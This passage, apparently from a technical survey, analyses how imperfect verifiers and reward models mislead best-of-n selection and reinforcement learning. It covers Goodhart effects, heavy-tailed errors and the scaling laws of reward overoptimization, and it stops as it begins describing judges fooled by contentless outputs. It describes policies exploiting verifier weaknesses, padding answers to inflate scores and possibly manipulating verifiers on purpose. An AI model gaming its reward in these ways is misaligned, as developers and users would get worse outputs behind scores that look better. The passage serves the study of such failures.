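Forecasting is harder with graded scores because n changes which part of the score range matters. *ROC-n-reroll* (Dorner, Chen and colleagues, 2025) analyzes this using the receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve. Each curve is for one question and one policy, and shows the TPR at every FPR the developer can get by moving the threshold. A threshold that accepts everything is at the top right, where both rates are 100%, and stricter thresholds are further down and to the left.

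Raising the threshold moves the filter towards the bottom left corner. Its precision still depends on the ratio of TPR to FPR, and as both approach zero this ratio approaches the slope of the curve at that corner. The ceiling is therefore

p · slope / (p · slope + 1 − p)

The slope measures how many times more likely a correct answer is than a wrong one to get a top score. If some correct answers outscore every wrong one, the ceiling is 100%. Dorner and colleagues prove that best-of-n approaches the same ceiling as n grows. If the curve's slope never increases from left to right, filtering with a suitable threshold does at least as well as best-of-n with the same average number of draws.

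With small budgets, other parts of the curve matter. For best-of-2, accuracy depends only on p and the area under the whole curve (the AUC):

accuracy = p² + 2p(1 − p) · AUC

The verifier with the rare error has p = 0.5 and an AUC of 0.998, so best-of-2 is right 74.9% of the time, compared with 75% for a perfect verifier. A test at n = 2 would barely distinguish the two. But the highest scores all belong to wrong answers, so the ROC curve starts flat, with a slope of zero at the corner, and best-of-n accuracy approaches zero as n grows.

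Dorner and colleagues prove that this problem is general. For any verifier whose best-of-n accuracy levels off below 100%, and any number of draws, there are other verifiers that match its accuracy almost exactly up to that number, but whose accuracy goes to 0% or to 100% as n keeps growing. The rare-error example suggests how this can happen. Giving the top scores to a tiny group of wrong answers, or of correct ones, has almost no effect on accuracy until n is large enough for that group to turn up.

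If a higher score never means a lower chance of being correct, the ROC curve is concave (its slope never rises from left to right), and best-of-n accuracy cannot decline as n grows. Even then, accuracy at small n doesn't show how much it will improve at larger n. It could stay where it is or rise as far as 100%.

Dorner and colleagues had Qwen3-1.7B answer grade-school maths questions and had larger models rate each answer from 0 to 10. On one question, best-of-n accuracy was almost the same with different verifiers up to three draws and then diverged. Over the whole GSM8K test set, a 4-billion-parameter verifier likewise matched a 32-billion-parameter one at small budgets, but a noticeable gap appeared at larger budgets. On individual questions, accuracies predicted from the ROC curve were very close to the measured ones. However, the researchers used the same 1,000 answers per question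 to draw the curve and to simulate the selection. The close match confirms the formulas, but it doesn't show that a developer could estimate the corner of the curve from a small labelled sample.

Such an estimate is difficult. With 500 wrong answers in the test set, the smallest nonzero FPR a developer can observe is 0.2%. Best-of-1,000 depends heavily on the part of the curve below that rate, where none of those wrong answers pass the verifier.

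Whether graded scores do better than a filter depends on how reliable the highest scores are. Iyengar compared the two using Weaver, which combines the scores of many weak verifiers into one. On MATH-500, the answer with the highest Weaver score was right 86% to 93% of the time, depending on the number of candidates, while filtering with AI judges reached about 81%. On the science questions of GPQA, the answer with the highest Weaver score was right only about 43% of the time, while a single judge call per answer reached 46% to 49%.

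### Candidates written with and without the score

In best-of-n and filtering, the policy writes its candidates without access to the score, so they are ordinary outputs. A developer could in principle predict the results of selection from a large enough labelled sample of ordinary outputs. The sample may have to be enormous, but best-of-n also limits the developer's risk, because it can make an error at most n times as common. If the policy makes a certain error once in a billion outputs, at most one in a million winners of best-of-1,000 will contain it.

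That protection disappears when the score influences what gets written next, as in reinforcement learning or a program that repeatedly revises a candidate after seeing its score. Such a search may end with outputs that the original policy would practically never have written, so no feasible sample of ordinary outputs would include them.

Repeated selection can turn the first kind of use into the second. Suppose a developer trains a policy to reproduce the winners of best-of-10 exactly, then runs best-of-10 on the new policy. The new winners have the same distribution as the winners of best-of-100 on the original policy. A third round is equivalent to best-of-1,000 and a sixth to best-of-1,000,000, although the developer never draws more than ten answers to a prompt at once. The share of winners containing the rare error above would rise from 1% in the first round to 9.5% in the second and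 63% in the third. Beirami and colleagues note that Meta used best-of-n winners to train Llama 2. Real training doesn't copy the winners exactly, so the share may grow more slowly or more quickly than this.

Dorner and colleagues suggest that the ceiling for filtering might also apply to policies trained by reinforcement learning with a pass/fail reward. They prove that as the KL penalty shrinks towards zero, the optimum P* approaches the distribution that filtering produces. P* raises the probability of every accepted output by the same factor, so the mix of correct and wrong answers among them stays the same.

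This depends on training finding that particular optimum. If the penalty is zero, every policy that writes only accepted outputs gets the maximum reward, including one that always gives the same wrong answer. With a tiny penalty, the policy closest to the original is the best of these, but only by a tiny amount, so a training run can easily end at one of the others. That policy's precision can be far below the ceiling, or above it if training happens to favour correct answers among those the verifier accepts.

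Stroebl and colleagues warn that models trained on an imperfect verifier may learn to exploit its weaknesses, although their experiments cover only resampling. In robotics, Wan and colleagues found that researchers evaluate verifiers in three ways. They check how well the verifier agrees with a fixed reference, how well a policy performs after training on it, and how it behaves when something searches for inputs that it scores wrongly. A verifier can do well on the fixed reference and badly under search, because the search can find errors that the reference set doesn't contain.

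## Regressional effects: selecting on a noisy score

In the rare-error example, one small group of wrong answers did all the damage. Selection also disappoints when the verifier has no such weak spot and merely errs at random, a little too high on one output and a little too low on the next. Suppose that

score = quality + noise

where the noise averages zero and is independent of quality. Independence means that the quality of an output tells you nothing about the size or direction of the verifier's error on it. The noise need not change from one scoring to the next. A judge may give the same answer the same score every time, and its errors still act as noise if they have nothing to do with quality.

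Let quality and noise both follow a normal (Gaussian) distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. An ordinary output of average quality is then at 0, and an output at 1 is better than about 84% of the others. The correlation ρ between score and quality is 1/√2, or 0.71. The verifier's pairwise accuracy is

1/2 + arcsin(ρ)/π = 75%

The difference in quality between two outputs and the difference in their noise can be the coordinates of a point on a graph. If quality and noise have equal variances, the point is equally likely to lie in any direction from the centre. The verifier picks the worse output when the noise difference has the opposite sign to the quality difference and is larger in magnitude. These cases fill two 45° wedges, or a quarter of the circle, so the verifier picks the worse output a quarter of the time.

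### Quality given the score

An output of quality q gets the score s only if its noise is exactly s − q. Among outputs with that score, the probability of quality q is therefore proportional to

exp(−q²/2σq²) · exp(−(s − q)²/2σz²)

where σq² is the variance of quality and σz² the variance of the noise. Completing the square shows that this is again a normal curve, with

average quality = s · σq² / (σq² + σz²)

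When the variances are equal, the fraction is one half. Quality and noise then have the same distribution and add up to s, so by symmetry each must average s/2.

The highest of 100 draws from a standard normal distribution averages 2.51. The scores here have a standard deviation of 1.41, so the winner of best-of-100 scores 3.5 on average, half from quality and half from noise.

| Draws | Winner's score | Winner's quality | Winner's quality with no noise |
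|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 2.2 | 1.1 | 1.5 |
| 100 | 3.5 | 1.8 | 2.5 |
| 1,000 | 4.6 | 2.3 | 3.2 |

Quality rises in every row. The noise makes the score exaggerate the gain, but a developer who takes more draws still gets better answers. At every n, the noisy verifier achieves 71% of the gain that a perfect one would. In the Gaussian case, this share always equals ρ.

### The optimizer's curse

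Smith and Winkler (2006) called the gap between score and quality the optimizer's curse. The chosen option tends to fall short of its estimate even when the estimates are unbiased. The verifier in the example is unbiased in their sense, because outputs of quality 1 score 1 on average. But the developer sees the score rather than the quality, and outputs that score 1 have an average quality of only 0.5.

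The optimizer's curse is strongest when the options are equally good. If three options are all worth 0 and each estimate has a standard deviation of 1, the highest estimate averages 0.85, all of it noise. The average gap between the highest estimate and that option's true value shrinks as the true values move apart. Smith and Winkler corrected some of their numbers in 2007, but this finding still held.

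Their Bayesian remedy replaces each estimate with the expected value given that estimate. In the example, this means halving every score. The halved scores predict quality correctly on average, but halving doesn't change the order of the outputs, so best-of-n picks the same winner. The adjustment changes the choice only when some scores are noisier than others. For example, an output that scores 3 with a noise variance of 1 has an expected quality of 1.5. One that scores 2.5 with a noise variance of 0.25 has an expected quality of 2.0, so it is the better pick.

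Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, tested the formula on language models that rewrite their own instructions. In each round, the model proposes four new versions of its instructions. The developer scores each on a small set of questions and keeps the best if it beats the current version. The question set is the verifier, and its scores are noisy because they depend on which questions happen to be in it. Hu and Tang used 600 separate questions to estimate each version's true accuracy.

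With 16 questions in the selection set, the winner's true advantage over the average candidate was between 1% and 51% of its measured advantage, depending on the model and the task. The Gaussian formula predicted this percentage with an average error of about 6 points across set sizes from 8 to 256 questions. Using the real distribution of effects, which had longer tails than a normal curve, reduced the error to about 3 points. When a whole run reused one set of 16 questions, the final score exceeded the true accuracy by 13 to 20 points, compared with 1 to 5 points for a set of 256.

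Noise can even lower quality if the candidates are worse than what they replace. Most rewrites after the first were harmful in these runs. Hu and Tang prove that if all candidates are equally harmful and the questions are fresh each time, the loop keeps accepting some of them by luck, so accuracy drifts down while every accepted change shows a measured gain. They saw such a decline in exploratory runs but not in their preregistered study. Standard best-of-n avoids this risk because independent noise can't push the winner's expected quality below that of a random draw.

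### Random errors in pass/fail verdicts

Noise does more harm to a filter, because a filter's precision has a ceiling. *Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs* (2026) describes an experiment with truly random errors. A small model answered each GSM8K question 32 times and was right 20.9% of the time. The researchers took a correct grader, flipped a share of its verdicts, and used it to choose among the 32 answers.

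| Verifier | Chosen answer is correct |
|---|---|
| No flips | 77.2% |
| 10% of verdicts flipped | 53.1% |
| 30% flipped | 28.7% |
| 50% flipped | 21.1% |
| Checks only the format | 21.3% |

If all the questions were equally hard, the precision formula would give 70% with one verdict in ten flipped and 38% with three in ten flipped. The measured figures are lower, most likely because some questions are much harder than others. Majority voting, which needs no verifier, reached 45.5%, well above the result with three verdicts in ten flipped. The format checker made no random errors, but it was useless for selection because format had little to do with correctness among these answers.

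### Why the verifier looks worse among the winners

If the developer runs best-of-100 on many prompts and measures the verifier's pairwise accuracy on the winners, accuracy in the Gaussian example drops from 75% to about 63%. The verifier has not changed, and the noise is still independent of quality.

Ordinary scores have a standard deviation of 1.41, but the winners' scores have a standard deviation of only about 0.61. Among outputs with the same score, quality still has a standard deviation of 0.71. Two winners therefore tend to have similar scores but quite different quality, and the small difference in score is weak evidence of which is better. The correlation between score and quality falls from 0.71 to about 0.39, which gives a pairwise accuracy of 63% by the arcsine formula. This figure assumes that the differences between winners' scores are normally distributed, which is nearly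 true. For winners of best-of-10, pairwise accuracy is about 67%.

Statisticians call this range restriction. In university admissions, for example, entrance test scores predict grades less well among admitted students than they would among all applicants. A drop in pairwise accuracy on optimized outputs therefore doesn't prove that the policy has found a flaw in the verifier. A better check is to compare the average quality of optimized and ordinary outputs that have the same score. Under the regressional effect, the two averages are equal. Outputs that score 3.5 have an average quality of 1.8, whether they are best-of-100 winners or ordinary outputs.

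### The tail of the noise

Whether quality keeps rising, as it does in the Gaussian result, depends on how rare very large errors are. Suppose half of the outputs have quality 1 and half have quality 0, and the developer keeps those that score at least t. A good output needs noise of at least t − 1 to be kept, and a bad one needs at least t, so the share of good outputs among those kept depends on how much rarer the larger error is.

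The table below gives the share of good outputs among those kept for three kinds of noise. The Gaussian noise has a standard deviation of 1. The exponential noise exceeds x with probability e⁻ˣ, and the power-law noise exceeds x with probability 1/x³ (for x ≥ 1).

| Threshold t | Gaussian | Exponential | Power law |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 2 | 87% | 73% | 89% |
| 4 | 98% | 73% | 70% |
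| 10 | over 99.9% | 73% | 58% |
| 100 | over 99.9% | 73% | 51% |

Gaussian noise of 10 is about 15,000 times rarer than noise of 9, so almost no bad outputs pass a high threshold. Exponential noise gets rarer by the same factor with every step, so raising the threshold has no further effect on the mix of good and bad outputs that pass. Power-law noise of 100 is almost as common as noise of 99, so at thresholds that high, being good no longer helps an output pass. At a threshold of 2, however, the power-law verifier performs best of the three.

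El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, turned this dependence into theorems. They keep only the highest-scoring fraction of outputs and ask what happens to the correlation between score and quality as that fraction shrinks. Goodhart's law is weak when the correlation falls to zero, so that further optimization is useless, and strong when the correlation turns negative and further optimization does harm. With noise independent of quality, they prove the following:

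- If quality lies between 0 and 1 and the noise is exponential, the correlation is exactly zero beyond a certain threshold and average quality stays constant.
- If both are Gaussian, the correlation approaches zero, but extremely slowly.
- If quality lies between 0 and 1 and the noise follows a power law, the correlation turns negative. Average quality rises at first, then falls back towards that of an unselected output.
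- If both follow power laws, the heavier tail wins. When quality has the heavier tail, the correlation approaches 1. When the noise does, the correlation turns negative.

The negative correlation arises because, when errors follow a power law, outputs that needed a larger error to pass the threshold tend to exceed it by more. Bad outputs need larger errors than good ones, so among the outputs that pass, the bad ones tend to have higher scores.

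El-Mhamdi and Hoang draw a rough rule from the power-law case. If the correlation on ordinary outputs is 0.9, a developer should keep at least about the top half of outputs, and if it is 0.99, at least the top 14%. Keeping only the top 1% requires a correlation of 0.99995. The rule is this strict because quality in this case has an upper limit and the noise does not. In one of their examples, quality also follows a power law but has a thinner tail than the noise, and the harm appears only when selection keeps as few as one output in 4 million.

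### Heavy tails and the KL penalty

*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) shows that a KL penalty, which keeps the policy close to its ordinary outputs, fails to offer protection when the error is heavy-tailed. Error is heavy-tailed when large errors become rarer more slowly than under any exponential distribution.

Suppose a verifier's scores on ordinary outputs exceed x with probability 1/x³. If a policy writes outputs that score above 1,000 in 1% of cases and otherwise behaves as before, its average score rises by about 15 points, and its KL divergence from the original policy is only 0.15 nats. If it instead writes outputs that score above a million in one case out of 100,000, the average again rises by about 15 points, but the divergence falls to 0.0003 nats. With rarer and higher scores, a policy can reach any average score with almost no divergence. If those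 scores come from error, its average quality barely changes, because it behaves as before in nearly all cases. Kwa and colleagues call this outcome catastrophic Goodhart.

Light tails rule this out. With Gaussian scores, producing outputs that score above 1,000 in 1% of cases would require a divergence of thousands of nats. Kwa and colleagues prove that if quality and error are independent and both light-tailed, and quality has no upper limit, then the optimal policy's average quality grows without bound as the developer relaxes the penalty. In the Gaussian example, the optimum P* from the previous section raises average quality and average noise by 1/β each, at a divergence of 1/β² nats. At 4 nats the average quality is 2 and the average score is 4, and at 9 nats they are 3 and 6.

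The theorem for heavy tails shows that such policies exist, but training may not find them. Kwa and colleagues think it more likely that score and divergence would both grow. A verifier with bounded scores, such as a judge that returns a probability, has no heavy tail and can't produce this failure, but it can still rank a rare error first.

Kwa and colleagues examined two open reward models to find out what tails real verifiers have. One of them, Starling 7B-alpha, scored 16,000 short texts written by Llama 7B-chat, and the scores looked approximately normal. The smaller model's scores on 30,000 strings of random tokens also looked approximately normal, but Starling's scores on random strings were ambiguous. They also searched for token sequences with very high scores. The best one scored 2.24, compared with an average of 0.33 for ordinary texts, but it was so improbable that writing it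 1% of the time would require 13.35 nats and raise the average score by only about 0.02.

This is fair evidence that these two models do not have the kind of heavy tail that makes a KL penalty useless. The evidence is about the scores rather than the errors, although a heavy-tailed error would normally show up in the score. A sample of 16,000 texts is also too small to measure errors much rarer than one in 16,000, and the search covered only a tiny part of the possible sequences.

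### Errors that depend on the output

The theorems that promise rising quality also assume that the error is independent of quality. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, drop this assumption. Let a be the variance of quality, b the variance of the error and c their covariance, which is zero if they are independent. If quality and error are jointly Gaussian, the average quality of outputs that score above a high threshold t is approximately

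t · (a + c) / (a + b + 2c)

Majka and El-Mhamdi prove this for a greater than b. They call the result benign because in this case quality always rises with the threshold, even though the correlation between quality and score among the top outputs goes to zero.

The numerator a + c is the covariance of score and quality on ordinary outputs. If score and quality are jointly Gaussian, average quality is a linear function of score, so the slope measured on a test set also holds at extreme scores. A verifier with any positive correlation with quality on the test set will therefore also improve quality under heavy selection. This isn't guaranteed for real verifiers, because the relationship between score and average quality may not be linear.

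In their other case, quality is never negative and averages 1, and the worst outputs tend to have the largest errors. If the error exceeds x with probability 1/x², outputs with an error above 10 have an average quality of 0.01. Selecting for higher and higher scores drives average quality toward zero, its minimum. Quality falls faster here if the error distribution has a lighter tail, because a large error is then even stronger evidence of a bad output.

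When a verifier's error depends on quality, it can limit how much selection improves quality even without heavy tails. Kwa and colleagues give an example in which quality follows the standard normal curve and the verifier is exact except on mediocre outputs, those with quality between −1 and 1. On these it makes Gaussian errors that average zero. Very high scores then come almost entirely from mediocre outputs with large positive errors, so average quality stays limited however high the threshold. (They give the limit as 0, but it works out at 1, since outputs at the top of the mediocre band need the smallest errors to reach a given score.) El-Mhamdi and Hoang prove that with heavy tails, selection can make quality fall without limit, even if the errors average zero and have the same variance at every level of quality.

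Their small simulation of a recommender system contains no random errors. They drew 100,000 settings of an algorithm and rated each with a measure that underestimates how much past recommendations shape a user's tastes. The measure had a 0.8 correlation with the user's true satisfaction. But the setting it ranked highest, with a rating of 61,099, had a true value of only 986. The best available setting had a true value of 56,539. *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (2026) similarly constructs a prediction model that is accurate on randomized, noiseless data and still picks a treatment worth nothing. Such errors do not shrink when the developer collects more data of the same kind.

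Real verifier errors do depend on the output. As described earlier, they are more common on strong models' wrong answers, and different judges tend to accept the same wrong answers.

Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, tested the Gaussian noise model on reward models directly. Under that model, pairwise accuracy fixes the fraction of a high score that is real quality:

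fraction = sin²(π · (accuracy − 1/2))

An accuracy of 75% gives one half, as in the example, while 90% gives 0.90 and 60% gives less than 0.10. Wen and colleagues computed this curve numerically, but it has this simple form. They then trained ten reward models on the same kind of data, randomly flipping a different share of the labels for each, and used each model in turn to supply the gold label for the others. Under best-of-n, some pairs lay well off the curve. Reward models of similar accuracy led to quite different results, and when one particular model supplied the gold label, the true score eventually fell for nearly all the others. Independent Gaussian noise cannot produce such a fall. Although the labels were flipped at random, a network trained on them has fixed errors that recur on similar outputs.

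Kwa and colleagues also infer that reward model errors probably depend on true quality. Other researchers had seen true quality fall when they optimized against small reward models. If the errors were light-tailed, as the measurements suggest, and independent of true quality, that fall would not have happened. Kwa and colleagues mention that those particular reward models may instead have had heavy-tailed errors.

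The noise model worked well for Hu and Tang because their errors came from sampling a few questions at random. It should also describe the part of a judge's error that changes from one run to the next. A developer can reduce that part by averaging several verdicts, but averaging does not reduce errors that the judge repeats every time.

### Answer length and the causal effect

A simple model of answer length makes it easy to compare the causal effect with noise. Suppose an answer's quality is the amount of useful information in it. Information takes up space, so among ordinary answers the better ones tend to be longer. Some writers are also wordier than others:

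length = information + wordiness

If information and wordiness are independent and vary equally, a verifier that scores only length has a correlation of 0.71 with quality and a pairwise accuracy of 75%. These figures match the noisy verifier's, because wordiness has the same effect here as noise did there. Best-of-100 would return answers about 3.5 units longer than average, with the extra length split equally between information and wordiness, at about 1.8 units each. Neither a static test nor a best-of-n experiment could distinguish the two verifiers.

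The difference appears when the policy can change length directly. Selection chooses among existing answers, and the longer ones contain more information on average. A policy in training may learn to repeat the question, add caveats and restate its conclusion, which raises the score without adding information. A policy that gained all of its 3.5 units this way would score as high as the best-of-100 winners with no gain in quality. The optimum P* would still raise information and wordiness equally, because equal changes in either add the same KL divergence. But padding is probably much easier to learn than new facts, so a real run may learn to pad instead.

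A developer can look for this problem by editing answers rather than collecting more. If padding an answer with empty sentences raises its score, the verifier rewards length itself. A correlation measured on ordinary answers can't show whether length improves answers or merely comes with the good ones, since it would be the same in both cases.

Pooling answers to different prompts can inflate a correlation, just as it can inflate AUC. In *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (Landesberg, 2026), GPT-5 scored four answers to each of 5,000 prompts. The correlation between GPT-5's scores and the reference scores was 0.47 across all answers but only 0.27 among answers to the same prompt. Differences between prompts made up 74% of the variance in GPT-5's scores and 81% in the reference scores. By these figures, differences among answers to the same prompt account for only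 about 0.06 of the 0.47.

Only the correlation of 0.27 helps with best-of-n. In the Gaussian model, the judge would deliver 27% of the gain from perfect selection, rather than the 47% implied by the overall correlation. The measured share was lower still, at 21%, partly because of ties. GPT-5 used only about 20 different scores and gave two answers to the same prompt the same score 67% of the time. When Landesberg asked it to compare two answers directly, the share rose from 21% to 61% on the same pairs. Some of these pairs were easy to judge because they included a deliberately bad answer.

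## Extremal effects: outputs unlike any in the test set

Length can also mislead a verifier without any noise or padding. Suppose that longer answers are better up to a point, and that an answer of L words has

quality = L − L²/800

Suppose an answer's quality depends on its length. Quality is 87.5 at 100 words and 187.5 at 300, reaches its maximum of 200 at 400 words, and falls back to zero at 800. Suppose also that the policy's ordinary answers are between 100 and 300 words. A verifier that gives longer answers higher scores then picks the better of any two ordinary answers, so its pairwise accuracy is 100%. Among answers of more than 400 words, the shorter one is always better, so the same verifier's pairwise accuracy is 0%.

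A developer can compare the verifier's scores with gold labels for outputs between 100 and 300 words long. Scores for longer outputs extrapolate the trend from that labeled range. The extremal effect occurs when optimization moves outputs into such an unlabeled region and the trend does not hold there.

More labels of the same kind would reduce noise but wouldn't help here. This verifier would still score perfectly on a million labelled answers of 100 to 300 words, though a few dozen labelled answers of 600 words would show its errors. The rare error described earlier is a borderline case, because a large enough sample of ordinary outputs would contain it.

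Best-of-n can't return a 600-word answer if the policy never writes one, but training can teach the policy to write them. Real policies have no such sharp limit, so best-of-n with many draws also reaches outputs that few labels cover. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* gives a similar example and reports that optimized policies in other OpenAI experiments wrote very long answers when short ones would have been better.

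### A reward model in place of people

That paper, by three OpenAI researchers, describes the founding experiment on this subject. Tracking true quality during optimization requires many human judgements, so the researchers used a model instead. Their gold label was the score from a 6-billion-parameter reward model that OpenAI had built for InstructGPT, an early instruction-following version of GPT-3.

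The policy, a GPT-3 model with 1.2 billion parameters, wrote pairs of answers to the same prompts, and the gold model marked the higher-scoring answer in each pair. The researchers trained smaller reward models, called proxies, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, on 90,000 of these comparisons. They then optimized answers against each proxy, by best-of-n or reinforcement learning, and recorded the gold score, which the optimization never used.

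The proxy's score kept rising. The gold score rose at first, reached a peak and then fell.

One prompt was a riddle about what is full of holes but still holds water. Among 10 answers, the one with the highest score from a 12-million-parameter proxy was "A sponge", with a proxy score of 0.23 and a gold score of 0.48. Among 100, it was a description of a tornado, with a proxy score of 0.90 but a gold score of −0.34. Among 30,000, it was an answer about potholes, with a gold score of 0.55. Results for a single prompt vary erratically, but averages over many prompts follow smooth curves.

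### The two curves and their peaks

Let d be the square root of the KL divergence from the original policy, and set the average gold score of the original policy to zero. The fitted curves are

best-of-n: gold score = d · (α − β · d)

reinforcement learning: gold score = d · (α − β · ln d)

The researchers fitted α and β separately for the two methods. This β is unrelated to the earlier β, which set the strength of the KL penalty. In the Gaussian noise example, the optimum P* raised quality in direct proportion to d, so noise of that kind would give a straight line. The β term measures how far the real curve bends below a straight line.

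For best-of-n, the slope of the curve is α − 2βd. It reaches zero at

d = α/2β

where the gold score is α²/4β. (A caption in the paper gives α/2β as the maximum score, but that is the distance at which the maximum occurs.) At twice that distance, or four times the KL divergence, the gold score is back to zero, and the selected answers are no better than random draws.

For example, with α = 1 and β = 0.2, the gold score peaks at 1.25 when the divergence is 6.25 nats, which takes about 1,400 draws. It returns to zero at 25 nats, which would take about 200 billion draws.

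For reinforcement learning, the slope is α − β · ln d − β, which reaches zero at

d = exp(α/β − 1)

At the peak, the gold score is β times the distance d. It returns to zero when d is e times as large, at about 7.4 times the KL divergence of the peak. Because β appears inside the exponential that gives the peak's position, a small error in the fitted β can cause a large error in the forecast. With α = 1, lowering β from 0.5 to 0.4 moves the peak from a KL divergence of 7.4 nats to 20.

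The best-of-n curve has stronger support than the reinforcement learning curve. The researchers chose the best-of-n form using data up to 1,000 draws (about 6 nats), then correctly predicted results up to 60,000 draws (about 10 nats). They chose the reinforcement learning curve after trying several others, and it probably fails near the starting point, where its slope is infinite.

### Proxy size, data and the KL penalty

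Larger proxies gave higher gold scores. As the proxy's parameter count increased, both coefficients of the best-of-n curve changed smoothly, and β fell. For reinforcement learning, one value of α worked for every proxy, so β alone accounted for the differences between them.

More training data also helped, although the coefficients followed no clean formula. Proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were hardly better than chance, whatever their size. Training on the same 2,000 comparisons four times did not change the gold score, while training on 8,000 different comparisons improved it substantially.

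The gold score peaked at almost the same divergence for policies of 1.2 and 6 billion parameters, and the gap between proxy and gold scores was nearly the same. The larger policy started out better and gained less, but it did not appear to exploit the proxy's weaknesses sooner. Two sizes are too few to establish a trend.

The KL penalty gave no measurable protection beyond what early stopping gave. With a penalty, the policy reached a higher proxy score at a given divergence, but its gold score depended only on the divergence. The researchers warn that this result may be sensitive to their training settings.

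Reinforcement learning also took far more KL divergence than best-of-n, both to raise the gold score and to lower it. A limit in nats that is safe for one method may therefore not be safe for the other. The two methods look more alike when the gold score is plotted against the proxy score, although reinforcement learning reached a higher peak gold score.

### Which effect bends the curve

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, the proxy's score rises roughly in proportion to d, and α is the corresponding slope for the gold score. The paper attributes the difference between these slopes to the regressional effect. It attributes the β term, and therefore the gold score's eventual decline, mainly to the extremal effect.

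This is plausible, but the researchers did not test it directly. A falling gold score rules out independent Gaussian noise as the only cause, but it does not show that the harmful outputs were unlike the proxy's training data. In the rare-error example, quality also rises and then falls, even though the errors occur among ordinary outputs. The fall in β with proxy size fits the extremal explanation, since larger models usually generalize better, but a larger proxy may also make fewer mistakes on ordinary outputs.

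The curves don't account for deliberate manipulation by the policy. The researchers warn that the laws may break down, possibly abruptly, once policies are capable of it, and they advise caution in extrapolating from their results.

They also calculated what would happen if a developer periodically collected new labels on the policy's current outputs and trained a new proxy. Suppose that each of k rounds covers a distance of d/k and that α and β stay the same. Each round adds (d/k) · (α − β · ln(d/k)), so the total is

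d · (α − β · ln d + β · ln k)

The new labels reduce the loss from the β term but not the regressional loss in α. By this formula, k rounds would move the peak k times as far out and make it k times as high. That can't continue indefinitely, and the researchers, who did not run the experiment, expect the formula to fail when the rounds become too short.

### The same shape without a reward model

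Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains a policy on human comparisons without a separate reward model. It raises the probability of preferred answers relative to rejected ones, measured against the original policy. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) tested DPO and two related methods on summaries of Reddit posts. The policies had 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters, and the gold measure was how often GPT-4 preferred the policy's summary to the one in the dataset.

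Quality again rose and then fell as the divergence grew. Policies with a loose limit on divergence often peaked after a quarter of the training data. The smallest policy began to decline almost immediately, while the largest showed little or no decline under one of the three methods. The 2022 curve for reinforcement learning fitted these results well, but a quadratic in d, the shape of the best-of-n curve, fitted about equally well, so the results support the rise and fall more strongly than they support either formula.

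Rafailov and colleagues also show how training on comparisons can favour an output that nobody compared. Suppose a prompt has three possible answers, A, B and C, and the original policy writes A and B equally often. One person preferred A to B, another preferred B to A, and nobody compared C with either. The DPO objective depends only on the relative probabilities of A and B. A policy that writes each half the time reaches the optimum, but so does one that always writes C. More comparisons of A with B would determine their ratio more precisely but would not constrain the probability of C.

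### How much more data helps

In *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) supplied a formula for the effect of the amount of training data, which the 2022 experiment lacked. Their gold model had 70 billion parameters and their proxies had 0.6 to 4 billion. They trained the proxies on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons and used them to select among up to 8,192 answers to each of 128 new prompts. The highest gold score grew roughly as √(ln M), where M is the number of comparisons.

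Their explanation starts from a model in which the quality of each answer is an independent draw from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. M comparisons involve at most 2M different answers. The labels contain no information about any other answer, so its expected quality is just the average. The most a policy can do is find the best labelled answer that suits the prompt. If a share p of all answers suits a given prompt, the gain in quality is at most

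σ · √(2 · ln(1 + 2pM))

With p = 1, increasing the number of comparisons from 600 to 300,000 raises this limit from 3.8σ to 5.2σ. The limit applies even if every label is right. In the experiment, the same slow growth appeared when randomness in the gold model's choices reversed 33.6% of the labels, although the fit was slightly looser.

The model also implies that a developer should let the KL divergence grow with the logarithm of the number of comparisons. Ten times as many comparisons would justify about 2.3 more nats.

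The assumption that labels on one answer carry no information about others is extreme, because real reward models generalize to similar answers. The model built on this assumption explains why the gain levels off but not why the gold score falls. An unlabelled answer has average quality in expectation, so choosing one by mistake would only lose the benefit of selection. For quality to drop below that of ordinary outputs, the proxy has to favour answers worse than average.

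The exact formula is also uncertain. For the smallest proxies, √(ln M) explained 99.2% of the variation in the peak gold score and ln M explained 99.0%, while a straight line in M explained only 57%. Diminishing returns are therefore well supported, but Aouad and colleagues tested only best-of-n and a simulated version of the optimum P*. They did not train a policy.

### The gold model's own errors

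The gold labels in these experiments came from other models, which also make mistakes. The gold model in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* scored the pothole answer slightly above "A sponge", although most people would probably say the sponge is the right answer to the riddle.

The central finding does not depend on whether the gold model agrees with people. All of the proxy's labels came from the gold model, so the proxy was supposed to predict the gold model's preferences. It was failing to do so when its score rose while the gold score fell.

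But the objection does limit what the curves show about human judgements. The gold model also had to score outputs unlike those it had learned from. If it overrated them, true quality peaked earlier or fell further than the curve shows, and if it underrated them, part of the decline was an artefact. The researchers acknowledge that reward models' errors may be correlated, and the experiment could not detect a mistake shared by the proxy and gold model. They also left out any gap between the labels and what people want. Their example of such a gap is a robot hand that learned from human feedback to look as if it were grasping a ball.

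In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) trained policies to write stories, using AI judges as proxies and a 32-billion-parameter judge as the gold label. One policy's gold rating, on a chess-style scale, rose to 803 and then fell to 501 by step 460. The gold judge agreed with Reddit users' votes on 79% of pairs of human-written stories. Raychev and colleagues point out that this does not establish its reliability on stories by a trained policy, and they treat it as a fixed reference point rather than a measure of writing quality. Gupta and Joshi cite a separate study in which the trained policy's outputs fooled that study's own gold judge as well.

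### Collapse onto contentless outputs

Some optimized outputs are obviously bad, even without a gold model to score them. In *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025) trained a 7-billion-parameter policy on about 30,000 questions. The verifier was a much larger model, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, which was given the correct answer to each question and checked whether the policy's answer matched it.

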